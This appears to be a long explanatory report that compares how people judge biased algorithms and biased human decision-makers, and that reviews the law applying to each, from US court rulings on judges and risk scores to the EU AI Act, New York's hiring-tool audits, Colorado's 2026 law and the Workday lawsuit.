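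Both groups of researchers therefore found that people care about what goes on in the mind of whoever discriminates, and that they think a machine has less of a mind than a person. It is harder to say whether the quality they see less of in machines is prejudice, free will or intention. In Study 2, Bigman and colleagues found that perceived intention also explained part of the gap.

Among the Norwegian workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their reactions to the human and to the algorithm, and those who said they knew least showed none. The sample is small and the workers rated their own knowledge, but ignorance about how software works is evidently not the main cause of the gap.

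### The employer's share of the blame

An algorithm cannot be ashamed or pay damages, so it matters more whether people are also softer on the company that uses it. In Study 3, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech twice. Participants first learned only how the company screened applications, and their outrage averaged 11.4 if a specialist did the screening and 23.6 if an algorithm did. After they learned about the discrimination, outrage rose to 60.2 with the specialist and 64.5 with the algorithm.

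Outrage toward the company with the algorithm rose less (41 points against 49), which the researchers count as support for their theory. Yet that company ended up facing at least as much outrage as the other. Some people object to automated screening even before any discrimination occurs, and this made up for the milder reaction to the discrimination. Asking people twice may also have affected their answers, since those who had already reported anger at the company could add to their first rating.

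Employers that automate hiring seem to get less praise as well as less blame. In Study 4, each participant judged two companies side by side, one that used a specialist to hire and one that used an algorithm. When both discriminated against women, participants judged the company with the algorithm a little less harshly (54.4 against 59.7). They also gave that company less credit when both did unusually well at hiring women (41.9 against 50.8).

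The largest gap was in legal liability. In Study 8, male participants read that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination and had to show "intentional prejudice". They rated the company's liability at 66.6 when a specialist had done the screening and 49.1 when an algorithm had. The difference is not surprising given that instruction, and participants may have been reading the rule sensibly. The study does not show that jurors would be more lenient towards an algorithm under the disparate impact rule, which does not require intent.

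### Why people expect less bias from algorithms

Before they hear of any particular decision, many people assume that a machine will be fairer than a person. Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, found this in seven studies and linked it to the beliefs that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional than people. Participants who thought they might face discrimination became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them.

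Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that when a decision left women or a racial group worse off, participants were less likely to call it biased if an algorithm had made it than if a person had. They believed that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who a person is, and so treats everyone equally. That belief can mislead even when it is true, as with the health-care software that underestimated how sick Black patients were even though it did not take race into account.

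Those who believe the process was fair attribute the disparity to the people it sorted, whereas anger at a prejudiced manager at least directs attention to the manager. Bonezzi and Ostinelli report that participants who attributed the disparity to the group were more inclined to accept stereotypes about it and less willing to act against the outcome.

These assumptions can change. Jago and Laurin also told participants that algorithms learn from records of human decisions. According to *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024), people who expected discrimination then no longer preferred the algorithm. Choi and Chao's own experiment found that reminding people of AI's possible biases reduced the advantage they gave it over a human. The size of any such advantage may therefore depend on recent news. Bigman and colleagues collected their data before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer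 people had dealt with an AI system directly.

### Identical loan assessments

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the reverse. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, one after another, with a prediction of how likely each was to repay. Half the participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and the other half read that a "statistical model" had. Both groups saw the same applicants and predictions.

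For each applicant, participants first guessed whether the prediction was right. Then they saw whether the applicant had repaid, and rated the prediction for fairness and other qualities. Four of the five men and four of the five women had repaid. In every version, the analyst or model wrongly expected four of these eight people to default. The errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and all four women who had repaid in the biased version.

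After the ten cases, participants gave the model lower marks on everything.

| Rating | Gap between model and analyst (d) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.27 |
| Fairness | −0.33 |
| How understandable the predictions were | −0.41 |
| Whether the participant's own bank should use it | −0.53 |

Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until the first error. Ratings then fell for both but stayed lower for the model. When the biased version made the error, fairness ratings fell further for the model than for the analyst (d = −0.43). When the unbiased version made it, the drops did not differ significantly.

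Mok and colleagues conclude that bias widens the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Each combination of predictor and version had only about 45 participants, so an effect of d = 0.4 could easily fail to reach significance. Mok and colleagues also do not report a direct test of whether the gap was larger with biased errors than with unbiased ones. And after a single error, participants had seen only one woman wrongly turned down, so they could hardly have known that the errors followed a pattern.

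Participants' closing comments were consistent with their ratings, though fewer than half wrote anything the researchers could classify. Among the classifiable comments, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. A quarter of the comments about the analyst contained praise, but only 6% of those about the model did. Two people who had seen the analyst reject every creditworthy woman described the analyst as fair.

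### Why the results conflict

The loan experiment and the hiring studies differ in several ways at once, and any of the differences could have reversed the result.

In six experiments with 2,794 people in all, Choi and Chao found that whenever a decision went against participants, they judged it fairer if a machine had made it than if a human had. This counts against the idea that people might feel little anger at a machine, because it means no harm, and still think its decisions less fair than a human's.

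In the first experiment, business students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project. Either a manager or an AI system settled the dispute. Students who lost rated the AI system 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale, while students who won rated the two about equally. In a second experiment, with American adults and a bonus at stake, the gap was 0.53 points. The researchers excluded 66 of the 243 students from the first experiment, mostly for failing to follow the instructions or remember the story, but the result held in later experiments with far fewer exclusions.

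In one of those experiments, students faced a real setback. They clicked on dots as fast as they could, and then an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their speed. All of them heard that they had done badly and had to do five more rounds. Those who thought the AI had judged them considered the judgment fairer than the others did.

Bigman and colleagues also asked about fairness in Study 3, after participants had learned of the discrimination. Ratings were very low for both companies, 17.9 with the algorithm and 20.3 with the specialist, and did not differ significantly. In Study 1, participants rated the algorithm's behaviour as less discriminatory than the specialist's (80.2 against 89.1), which is a judgment about the decision, not an emotion. So whether a study measured outrage or fairness does not explain why the loan model was rated worse.

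A more promising explanation is that participants in the loan experiment saw individual mistakes, whereas those in the hiring studies read about a pattern. Readers of the AeonTech story learned from an audit that women systematically received lower ratings, so they did not have to spot the bias themselves, and they never saw a good applicant being turned away. Participants in the loan experiment watched predictions fail one at a time, and nobody told them that the failures all fell on women.

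People can miss bias when they have to find it themselves. In the experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), participants worked with a biased hiring program's scores, and only some noticed the bias. The others corrected the scores as if the program were merely inaccurate. Participants in the loan experiment may likewise have marked the model down for its errors. Earlier experiments on "algorithm aversion", which Mok and colleagues review, found that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake.

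This would also account for Choi and Chao's results, because their losing interns never found out that the decision was wrong. But it doesn't fit well with the finding, if real, that the loan model lost more ground after biased errors than after unbiased ones. None of these experiments varied both who decides and whether people read about a pattern or watch single errors. This would be easy to do with the loan cases, by telling half the participants at the start that the predictions are worse for women.

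The third possibility is that people were judging the discriminatory act in the human case and the use of a machine at all in the other. Bigman and colleagues' Study 3 separates these reactions because it measured outrage both before and after the discrimination came to light. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, rating it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen applications than for a specialist (57.4 against 73.4). They then reacted less to the algorithm's discrimination than to the specialist's. If participants answer only one question at the end, their answer mixes the two reactions.

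An objection to statistical models in principle does not seem to explain the loan experiment, even though the largest gap there concerned whether a bank should use the model. Participants with that objection should have rated the model lower from the first applicant, and they did not.

Visible errors are therefore the most likely reason for the conflict, though the evidence comes from comparing different experiments. If so, someone who reads about a biased program in a newspaper may be more forgiving of it than someone who has watched it fail.

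*Artificial fairness?* (2021), an experiment on police decisions, found no overall difference in how unbiased people thought a decision was with or without an algorithm, but the result varied by scenario. Participants also thought a decision was less biased if it turned out well, regardless of who made it, although a lucky outcome is not evidence about bias.

### The feeling of understanding a person

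People often object that they cannot see how an algorithm reached its decision, although they usually cannot see how a person reached one either. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) call the person a "human black-box" and argue that people only think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

In the loan experiment, for example, participants saw the same facts about each applicant and the same predicted chance of repayment, and neither the analyst nor the model gave any reasons. Yet after the ten cases, they rated the analyst's predictions as easier to understand than the model's (d = 0.41). The ratings they gave during the cases differed less, and not significantly. Of those who commented on the model, 35% found it hard to understand, compared with 25% for the analyst.

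Readers can easily imagine why an analyst might distrust an applicant with a large loan and a short job history, but the analyst may have had other reasons. When readers try to explain a statistical model's decision, it is more obvious to them that they are guessing. This could help explain why a judge's bias goes unquestioned. People immediately think of a plausible reason for a severe sentence, which makes them less likely to ask for an explanation.

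### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

People are poor at seeing bias in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether an algorithm could help people see their own biases. They asked people to make ratings and then to say how much bias had influenced either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own.

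To rule out the possibility that an algorithm had exaggerated participants' biases, the researchers showed some participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had produced them. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, people still saw more bias than when they knew the ratings were theirs. The effect persisted when participants were offered a cash bonus for giving the same answer as another participant who had seen the same decisions, so people were not just protecting their reputation. The effect also appeared among women and Black participants.

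In experiments by Celiktutan and colleagues, participants thought that race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for legitimate considerations such as user reviews. Those with the largest blind spots saw the largest difference in the influence of race. Participants were also more willing to correct ratings they thought an algorithm had made.

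These experiments compare an algorithm with oneself, whereas Jago and Laurin, and Bonezzi and Ostinelli, compared it with another person, so the results need not contradict the finding that people expect less bias from machines. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm trained on their own decisions, but they judged themselves more leniently. A recruiter who would reject any suggestion of personal bias might see bias in a program that had learned to copy the recruiter's choices.

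### People in the targeted group

Most participants in these experiments were bystanders. Members of the disadvantaged group might react differently, and surveys suggest they trust algorithms less. In a Pew survey of 4,594 US adults, 25% of white respondents and 45% of Black respondents thought financial algorithms were unfair. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 49% and 61%. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) cite this survey and ask what makes members of a targeted group turn against the company responsible.

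In one experiment, 191 women read about a company whose recruiting algorithm was biased either against women or in their favour. Their attitudes to the company averaged 2.53 out of 7 when the bias was against women and 3.55 when it was in their favour. Women who thought the algorithm had relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are emotional, disliked the company more.

Three further experiments varied the cause of the bias. The table shows participants' reactions to an algorithm that discriminated against their own group, on scales from 1 to 7 where higher is more favourable.

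| Participants and story | Cause of the bias in the story | With that cause | With no cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans, face recognition at a hospital | Training data that under-represented the group | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans, car insurance premiums | Proxies correlated with race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women, a university's online courses | Past statistics about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

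Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that participants are offended when a machine relies on unrepresentative data or proxies because this resembles how people sort one another into social groups. They argue that discrimination based on statistics causes less resentment because statistics look objective. A simpler explanation is that participants see the first two causes as a company's carelessness and the third as an excuse. Each cause also appeared in a different story, so the sizes of their effects cannot be compared.

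Women rated the university no worse when its algorithm discriminated against women on the basis of past data than when it favoured them. They rated it slightly better (4.66 against 4.23), though the difference was not quite significant. In the hospital story, African American participants who read no explanation also did not judge discrimination against their group more harshly than favouritism towards it.

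Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also examined 2,244 complaints mentioning algorithms, software or automation that older Americans had sent to a federal consumer agency. Complaints with words such as "unfair" or "biased" were more negative in tone. Those words are themselves negative, so this result was almost inevitable, and the complaints add little to the experiments.

None of these studies included a human decision-maker, so they cannot show whether participants would have resented a prejudiced manager more. The experiments that did include one provide only tentative evidence. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups, like everyone else, were less likely to see bias in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. In the British replication by Bigman and colleagues, women distinguished less than men did between a sexist specialist and a sexist algorithm, but the researchers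 had not planned that comparison.

People also disagree about which algorithms are biased. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, described hiring and bail programs to 1,193 people, again without a human for comparison. Participants of every political leaning condemned a program that favoured historically privileged groups and approved of one that ignored group membership. They split over a program that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals liked it as much as the neutral program, while conservatives disliked it as much as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, members of racial minorities supported it and members of the dominant group opposed it. Part of the disagreement came from different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Telling participants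 that the system had been unjust did not change their views of the program.

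## What the law requires of human judges and of machines

To challenge a biased decision, people need evidence that a court or regulator will accept. Someone who accuses a court judge of bias usually has to show, after the ruling, that the judge was biased in that case. Several newer laws instead require the makers or users of software to test it, document it or announce it before it affects anyone. But some of the strictest of these laws do not apply yet, and older discrimination law treats a prejudiced manager and a biased program much alike.

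### Reasons and appeals

Judges normally have to explain their decisions. A US federal judge must state the reasons for a sentence in open court, and the European Court of Human Rights treats giving reasons as part of a fair trial. A few lines are often enough, and most criminal juries give no reasons. Stated reasons may also be incomplete. For example, the judges who awarded less money after ruling on an irrelevant $75,000 limit could have written sensible explanations without mentioning that figure.

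Appeal courts correct legal errors but give trial judges wide latitude on matters such as the length of a sentence. In Gall v. United States (2007), the trial judge had given a former drug dealer three years' probation, although the sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand and held that an appeal court may not overturn a sentence merely because it would have chosen a different one.

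This deference makes sense because the trial judge heard the evidence in person, but it can protect a consistent bias. Suppose an appeal court would accept any sentence between 18 and 36 months for an offence. If a judge gives white defendants 24 months and Black defendants 30, every one of those sentences will probably survive an appeal unless the judge says something that reveals the bias.

### Recusal and immunity

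Recusal, in which a judge steps aside from a case, protects people from bias before a decision. US federal judges must step aside whenever someone could reasonably question their impartiality, so a person asking for recusal does not have to prove actual bias. The Constitution also sets a minimum standard for recusal. In Caperton v. Massey (2009), a coal executive had spent $3 million helping to elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court, where the judge then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The Supreme Court ruled that the risk of bias was too great for the judge to take part.

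Money and family ties can therefore disqualify a judge, but past decisions rarely do. The Supreme Court said in Liteky v. United States (1994) that a judge's rulings almost never justify recusal by themselves. Immigration judges are subject to separate rules, but by the same reasoning, a claimant would be very unlikely to get the Miami judge who granted 5% of Colombian asylum claims disqualified by citing that figure alone. The judge whose impartiality is in doubt usually makes the first decision on a request for recusal.

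Victims of a biased ruling cannot normally sue the judge for damages. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl had no hearing and no lawyer, and she believed she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because approving the request was a judicial act within the court's general powers. Immunity lets judges rule against powerful people without fear of lawsuits. It leaves appeals, professional discipline and removal from office as the main ways to hold a judge accountable.

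### Statistics and the death penalty

McCleskey v. Kemp (1987) shows that statistical evidence may do little to help an individual defendant. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study in which the law professor David Baldus and colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The table gives the share of cases that ended in a death sentence.

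| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

After accounting for 39 other facts about the cases, Baldus estimated that having a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. Odds differ from probability, so if a certain kind of killing led to a death sentence in 10% of cases with a Black victim, it would do so in about 32% of cases with a white victim.

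The Supreme Court assumed the study was statistically sound but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. It required proof that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority noted that courts accept statistics more readily in employment cases, which involve fewer people and fewer considerations, and where the employer can explain its choices. Each capital jury is different, and courts do not ask jurors to justify their verdicts years later. The majority also feared that a ruling for McCleskey would expose many other kinds of sentence to the same challenge.

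Statistics about a group are hard to apply to one person. In the example above, 100 killings of white victims would produce 32 death sentences instead of 10. About 22 of the 32 prisoners would have been sentenced to death because of the victim's race, but no one could identify them from the statistics. A rule that requires proof in each case would leave all 22 without a remedy.

California departs from this approach. Its Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to show that people of their race receive heavier sentences than others in similar cases, without having to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

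### France's ban on comparing named judges

Since March 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they decide. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. A French version of *Refugee Roulette* that ranked named asylum judges by grant rate would probably be a crime. Researchers can still compare courts or types of case.

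France's Constitutional Council accepted the ban as a way to prevent people from pressuring judges or trying to choose a favourable one. Those concerns are reasonable, but the ban also hides differences between judges that randomly assigning cases can reveal.

French law also bars courts from using automated processing designed to evaluate a person's personality as the basis for any decision that assesses that person's behaviour.

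### Referees' mistakes

Under the "field of play" doctrine, the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes from most Olympic sports, generally lets officials' decisions stand even when they were wrong. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnastics judges gave Yang Tae-young of South Korea a starting value of 9.9 for a parallel bars routine that should have started from 10. Yang finished third in the all-around competition, 0.049 points behind the American winner, Paul Hamm. The gymnastics federation suspended three officials, but the court refused to change the result, partly because nobody could know how the remaining routines would have gone if the score had been right.

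The tribunal makes an exception for bad faith. In a 2002 speed skating case, it said that a challenger generally needs direct evidence of bad faith, including some sign of preference for or prejudice against an athlete or team. Showing that no sensible official would have made the decision is not enough.

A pattern in a judge's past marks is indirect evidence, so it would probably fail this test, as would the French judge's wide margin in the 2026 ice dance final. Such evidence can still lead to a judge's punishment, even though it may not help the athlete who lost. The International Skating Union suspended a Chinese skating judge on this kind of evidence in 2018.

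### A risk score at sentencing

State v. Loomis (2016) is the best-known American ruling on risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

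The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts used to calculate the score, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate. But it forbade judges to let a score decide a sentence and required them to explain what else supported their decision. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority defendants as high-risk disproportionately often.

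Wisconsin requires no similar warning about a judge's own sentencing record, so the court formally held the score to a stricter standard. In practice, the warnings require little. A judge who reads that some studies have raised concerns does not learn how large the problem is or how much to adjust for it. The court also did not make the company reveal its formula, and it did not require any particular test for bias.

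Suing the maker of a score is also hard. A New Jersey mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a court released a man who then allegedly killed her son. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

### The rules for machines in December 2026

Lawmakers have recently rewritten or postponed several of the main rules for software. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) delayed the central part of the EU's AI Act. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the replacement with new Californian rules that start on the same day.

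| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | No predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data checks, testing, documentation and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and courts |
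| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit of hiring tools | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review | For decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | From 1 January 2027 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's "high-risk" list includes programs that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or determine eligibility for public benefits. It also includes programs that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act lists these court programs because of the risk of "potential biases, errors and opacity", as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 61*. Human judges present the same risks, but no EU rule requires anyone to test a judge for them before the judge hears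 a case.

Once the postponed duties apply, a company will have to do much of this work before it sells a high-risk system. It must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, measure the system's accuracy, keep technical records and assess the risks. It must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

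For hiring, credit and court systems, the company checks its own compliance with these duties and needs no outside auditor. The Act does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, or whether to compare selection rates, error rates or calibration, which often conflict. European standards bodies were supposed to supply technical detail but missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, had appeared by then.

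Human oversight is not a complete safeguard against bias either, since in one study most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm made worse predictions than it did.

Some borderline court tools may fall outside the rules. In guidance on this category, the European Commission reasons that a program which only transcribes hearings does not interpret facts or law, even if its mistakes could affect someone's rights. A program that transcribes some accents badly could therefore disadvantage witnesses who have them without counting as high-risk. Simple formulas may also be exempt, because the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The points checklists common in American bail courts could be hard to classify, because their designers often derive the points from data.

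The amended Act gives courts and other public authorities until 2 August 2030 to meet the new duties for high-risk systems already in use when those duties start, unless a system's design changes significantly sooner.

The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. A company usually cannot tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without data on people's ethnicity, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a lets the makers and users of AI systems process it to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they follow strict security and deletion rules. France's ban does almost the opposite for judges, because it forbids using their names to compare their decisions. But Article 4a mostly permits checks for bias, and it expressly creates no duty to carry them out for AI systems outside the high-risk category.

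### Fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still give their view, contest the outcome and demand that a human look at the case.

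A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. In 2025, the same court ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. If the company says its formula is a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

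If a bank employee reads an applicant's file without using a score and rejects the applicant, Article 22 gives that person no similar right. They can still ask for a copy of their data and complain of discrimination, but they cannot insist that a second person or a computer reconsider the case.

California's new rules also depend on how much a human contributes. They apply only when software makes a decision without human involvement, according to Zweifel-Keegan. To count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by giving a recruiter this role, even if the recruiter is biased.

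### New York's audits and who carries them out

New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no ratios for age or disability, so a tool could go through its yearly audit without anyone checking whether it rejects older applicants.

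Few employers seem to have published an audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if software substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or uses no software that the law covers.

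The city agency responsible for enforcement has had the same trouble. New York State's Comptroller examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency struggled to find violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations. The sample is too small to give a citywide rate, and the possible violations are not proven, but the gap suggests that the agency's checks were weak. The Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of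 NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact in advance. Businesses objected to the burden. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes the change as a move from risk management towards disclosure and consumer rights.

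Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Bail and sentencing are not on the list. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

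The human reviewer must have the power to overrule the software, must look at the underlying evidence and must "not default to the system output". This is stricter than the review a convicted defendant can expect, because an appeal court usually starts from the trial judge's decision and asks only whether it was reasonable. But nobody has to show that the reviewer is any less biased than the software.

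If a Colorado manager rejects a job applicant without using software, the applicant gets neither the explanation nor the review. But federal law already requires US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Colorado lets a lender rely on the federal notice if it also contains what the new state law requires.

Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the state takes them to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

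Draft rules from October 2026 came with a statement that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for a delay of at least a year. For a rejected applicant, the statement suggests that accidental bias will not be a priority.

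### Employers and their software

The new law adds duties for companies that use software and leaves their existing duties in place. Under the law, using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. US employers were already responsible for discriminatory hiring, whether a manager or a program made the decision.

An applicant who claims disparate impact under federal employment law must identify a hiring practice and show, usually with statistics, that it harms one group more than others, but does not have to prove prejudice. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative that does less harm. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that this approach covers supervisors' personal judgments as well as formal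 tests, so it applies to both people and software. Age claims are harder to win, because the employer needs only a reasonable explanation other than age.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but now without the government's help. The change affects decisions by people too, but it probably matters more for software, because a program has no intentions and disparate impact is often the only practical claim against it.

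Applicants may find it easier to sue as a group over a program's decisions than over those of many separate managers. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to bring a joint claim over pay and promotion. The Supreme Court did not let them sue as a group, mainly because thousands of local managers had made the decisions without a common policy. A single program that scores every applicant is much closer to a common policy.

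### Mobley v. Workday

A case in California is now testing how far a company that supplies hiring software is responsible for discrimination. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose programs many large employers use to process job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) reports his claim that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

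Workday argued that it was not liable because it was not Mobley's employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

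In May 2025, she let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday's customers use its tools in different ways, but she regarded its recommendation system as a common policy that might have affected all of these applicants. This preliminary step required less proof than the Wal-Mart women had needed, and Workday can ask her to reconsider it once there is more evidence.

Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" from a California-based company, since it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead. In June 2026, the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

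In that ruling, the court allowed the claims to proceed without deciding whether the software was biased. Workday denies that it was and says its customers make the hiring decisions. To win on disparate impact, the applicants will need evidence that the software itself put them at a disadvantage, not just that employers who used it rejected older people more often. Workday's records could provide that evidence, and an expert might be able to rerun old applications with the ages changed.

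## Arguments for and against holding machines to a stricter standard

New York requires employers to test hiring software for bias, but not the managers who make the same decisions without it. People may accept untested judges but demand tests of machines because they presume that someone can question a judge about a ruling, blame the judge if the answer is poor, and correct the mistake. Nobody is accountable for a program in this way until an organisation arranges it, for instance by naming an official who must answer for the program's errors.

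This accountability thesis is partly a psychological claim about what people demand before any bias is found. The hiring experiments seem to conflict with it, because people were angrier at a specialist who discriminated than at an algorithm, but those participants were reacting to bias that an audit had already found. Anger is one way of holding a person to account, and people who expect to be able to blame a judge later may see less need to test the judge now.

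Those experiments did not vary whether anyone could discipline the specialist or answer for the algorithm, so they don't test the thesis. In a direct test, researchers would tell some participants that nobody can sue or remove a certain judge, and tell others that a named official hears complaints about a certain program. If the thesis is right, participants should then want more testing of the judge and less of the program. People may also hold software to a stricter standard because it is cheap to test, because it is newer than courts, or because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions, as Young (2022) notes in a summary of research on that illusion.

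### Whether judges really answer for their bias

The thesis also assumes that human decision-makers are accountable. The evidence that they are is much stronger for single rulings than for patterns of bias.

Career incentives can discourage bias or reward it. Biased ski-jumping judges were less likely to be picked for the Olympics, while biased skating judges were more likely to be. Elected court judges answer to voters, who may not care about bias. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found that judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of their political cycle than at the beginning. These judges were responding to voters, who were probably rewarding severity rather than fairness.

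Monitoring seems to reduce bias somewhat, although the evidence from baseball umpires and other sports officials is uncertain. Few courts compare their judges' records as a league can compare its umpires' calls. Appeals are much more widely available, but an appeal court usually reviews one decision and defers to the trial judge on much of it, especially on which witnesses to believe, because the judge saw them in person. A judge who tends to disbelieve witnesses from one group could therefore go uncorrected for years.

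People don't always decide better when they know they will have to justify a decision. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this and found that accountability led to more careful thinking mainly when people learned of it before deciding, had to defend how they reached the decision, and did not know their audience's views. People who knew those views tended to adopt them.

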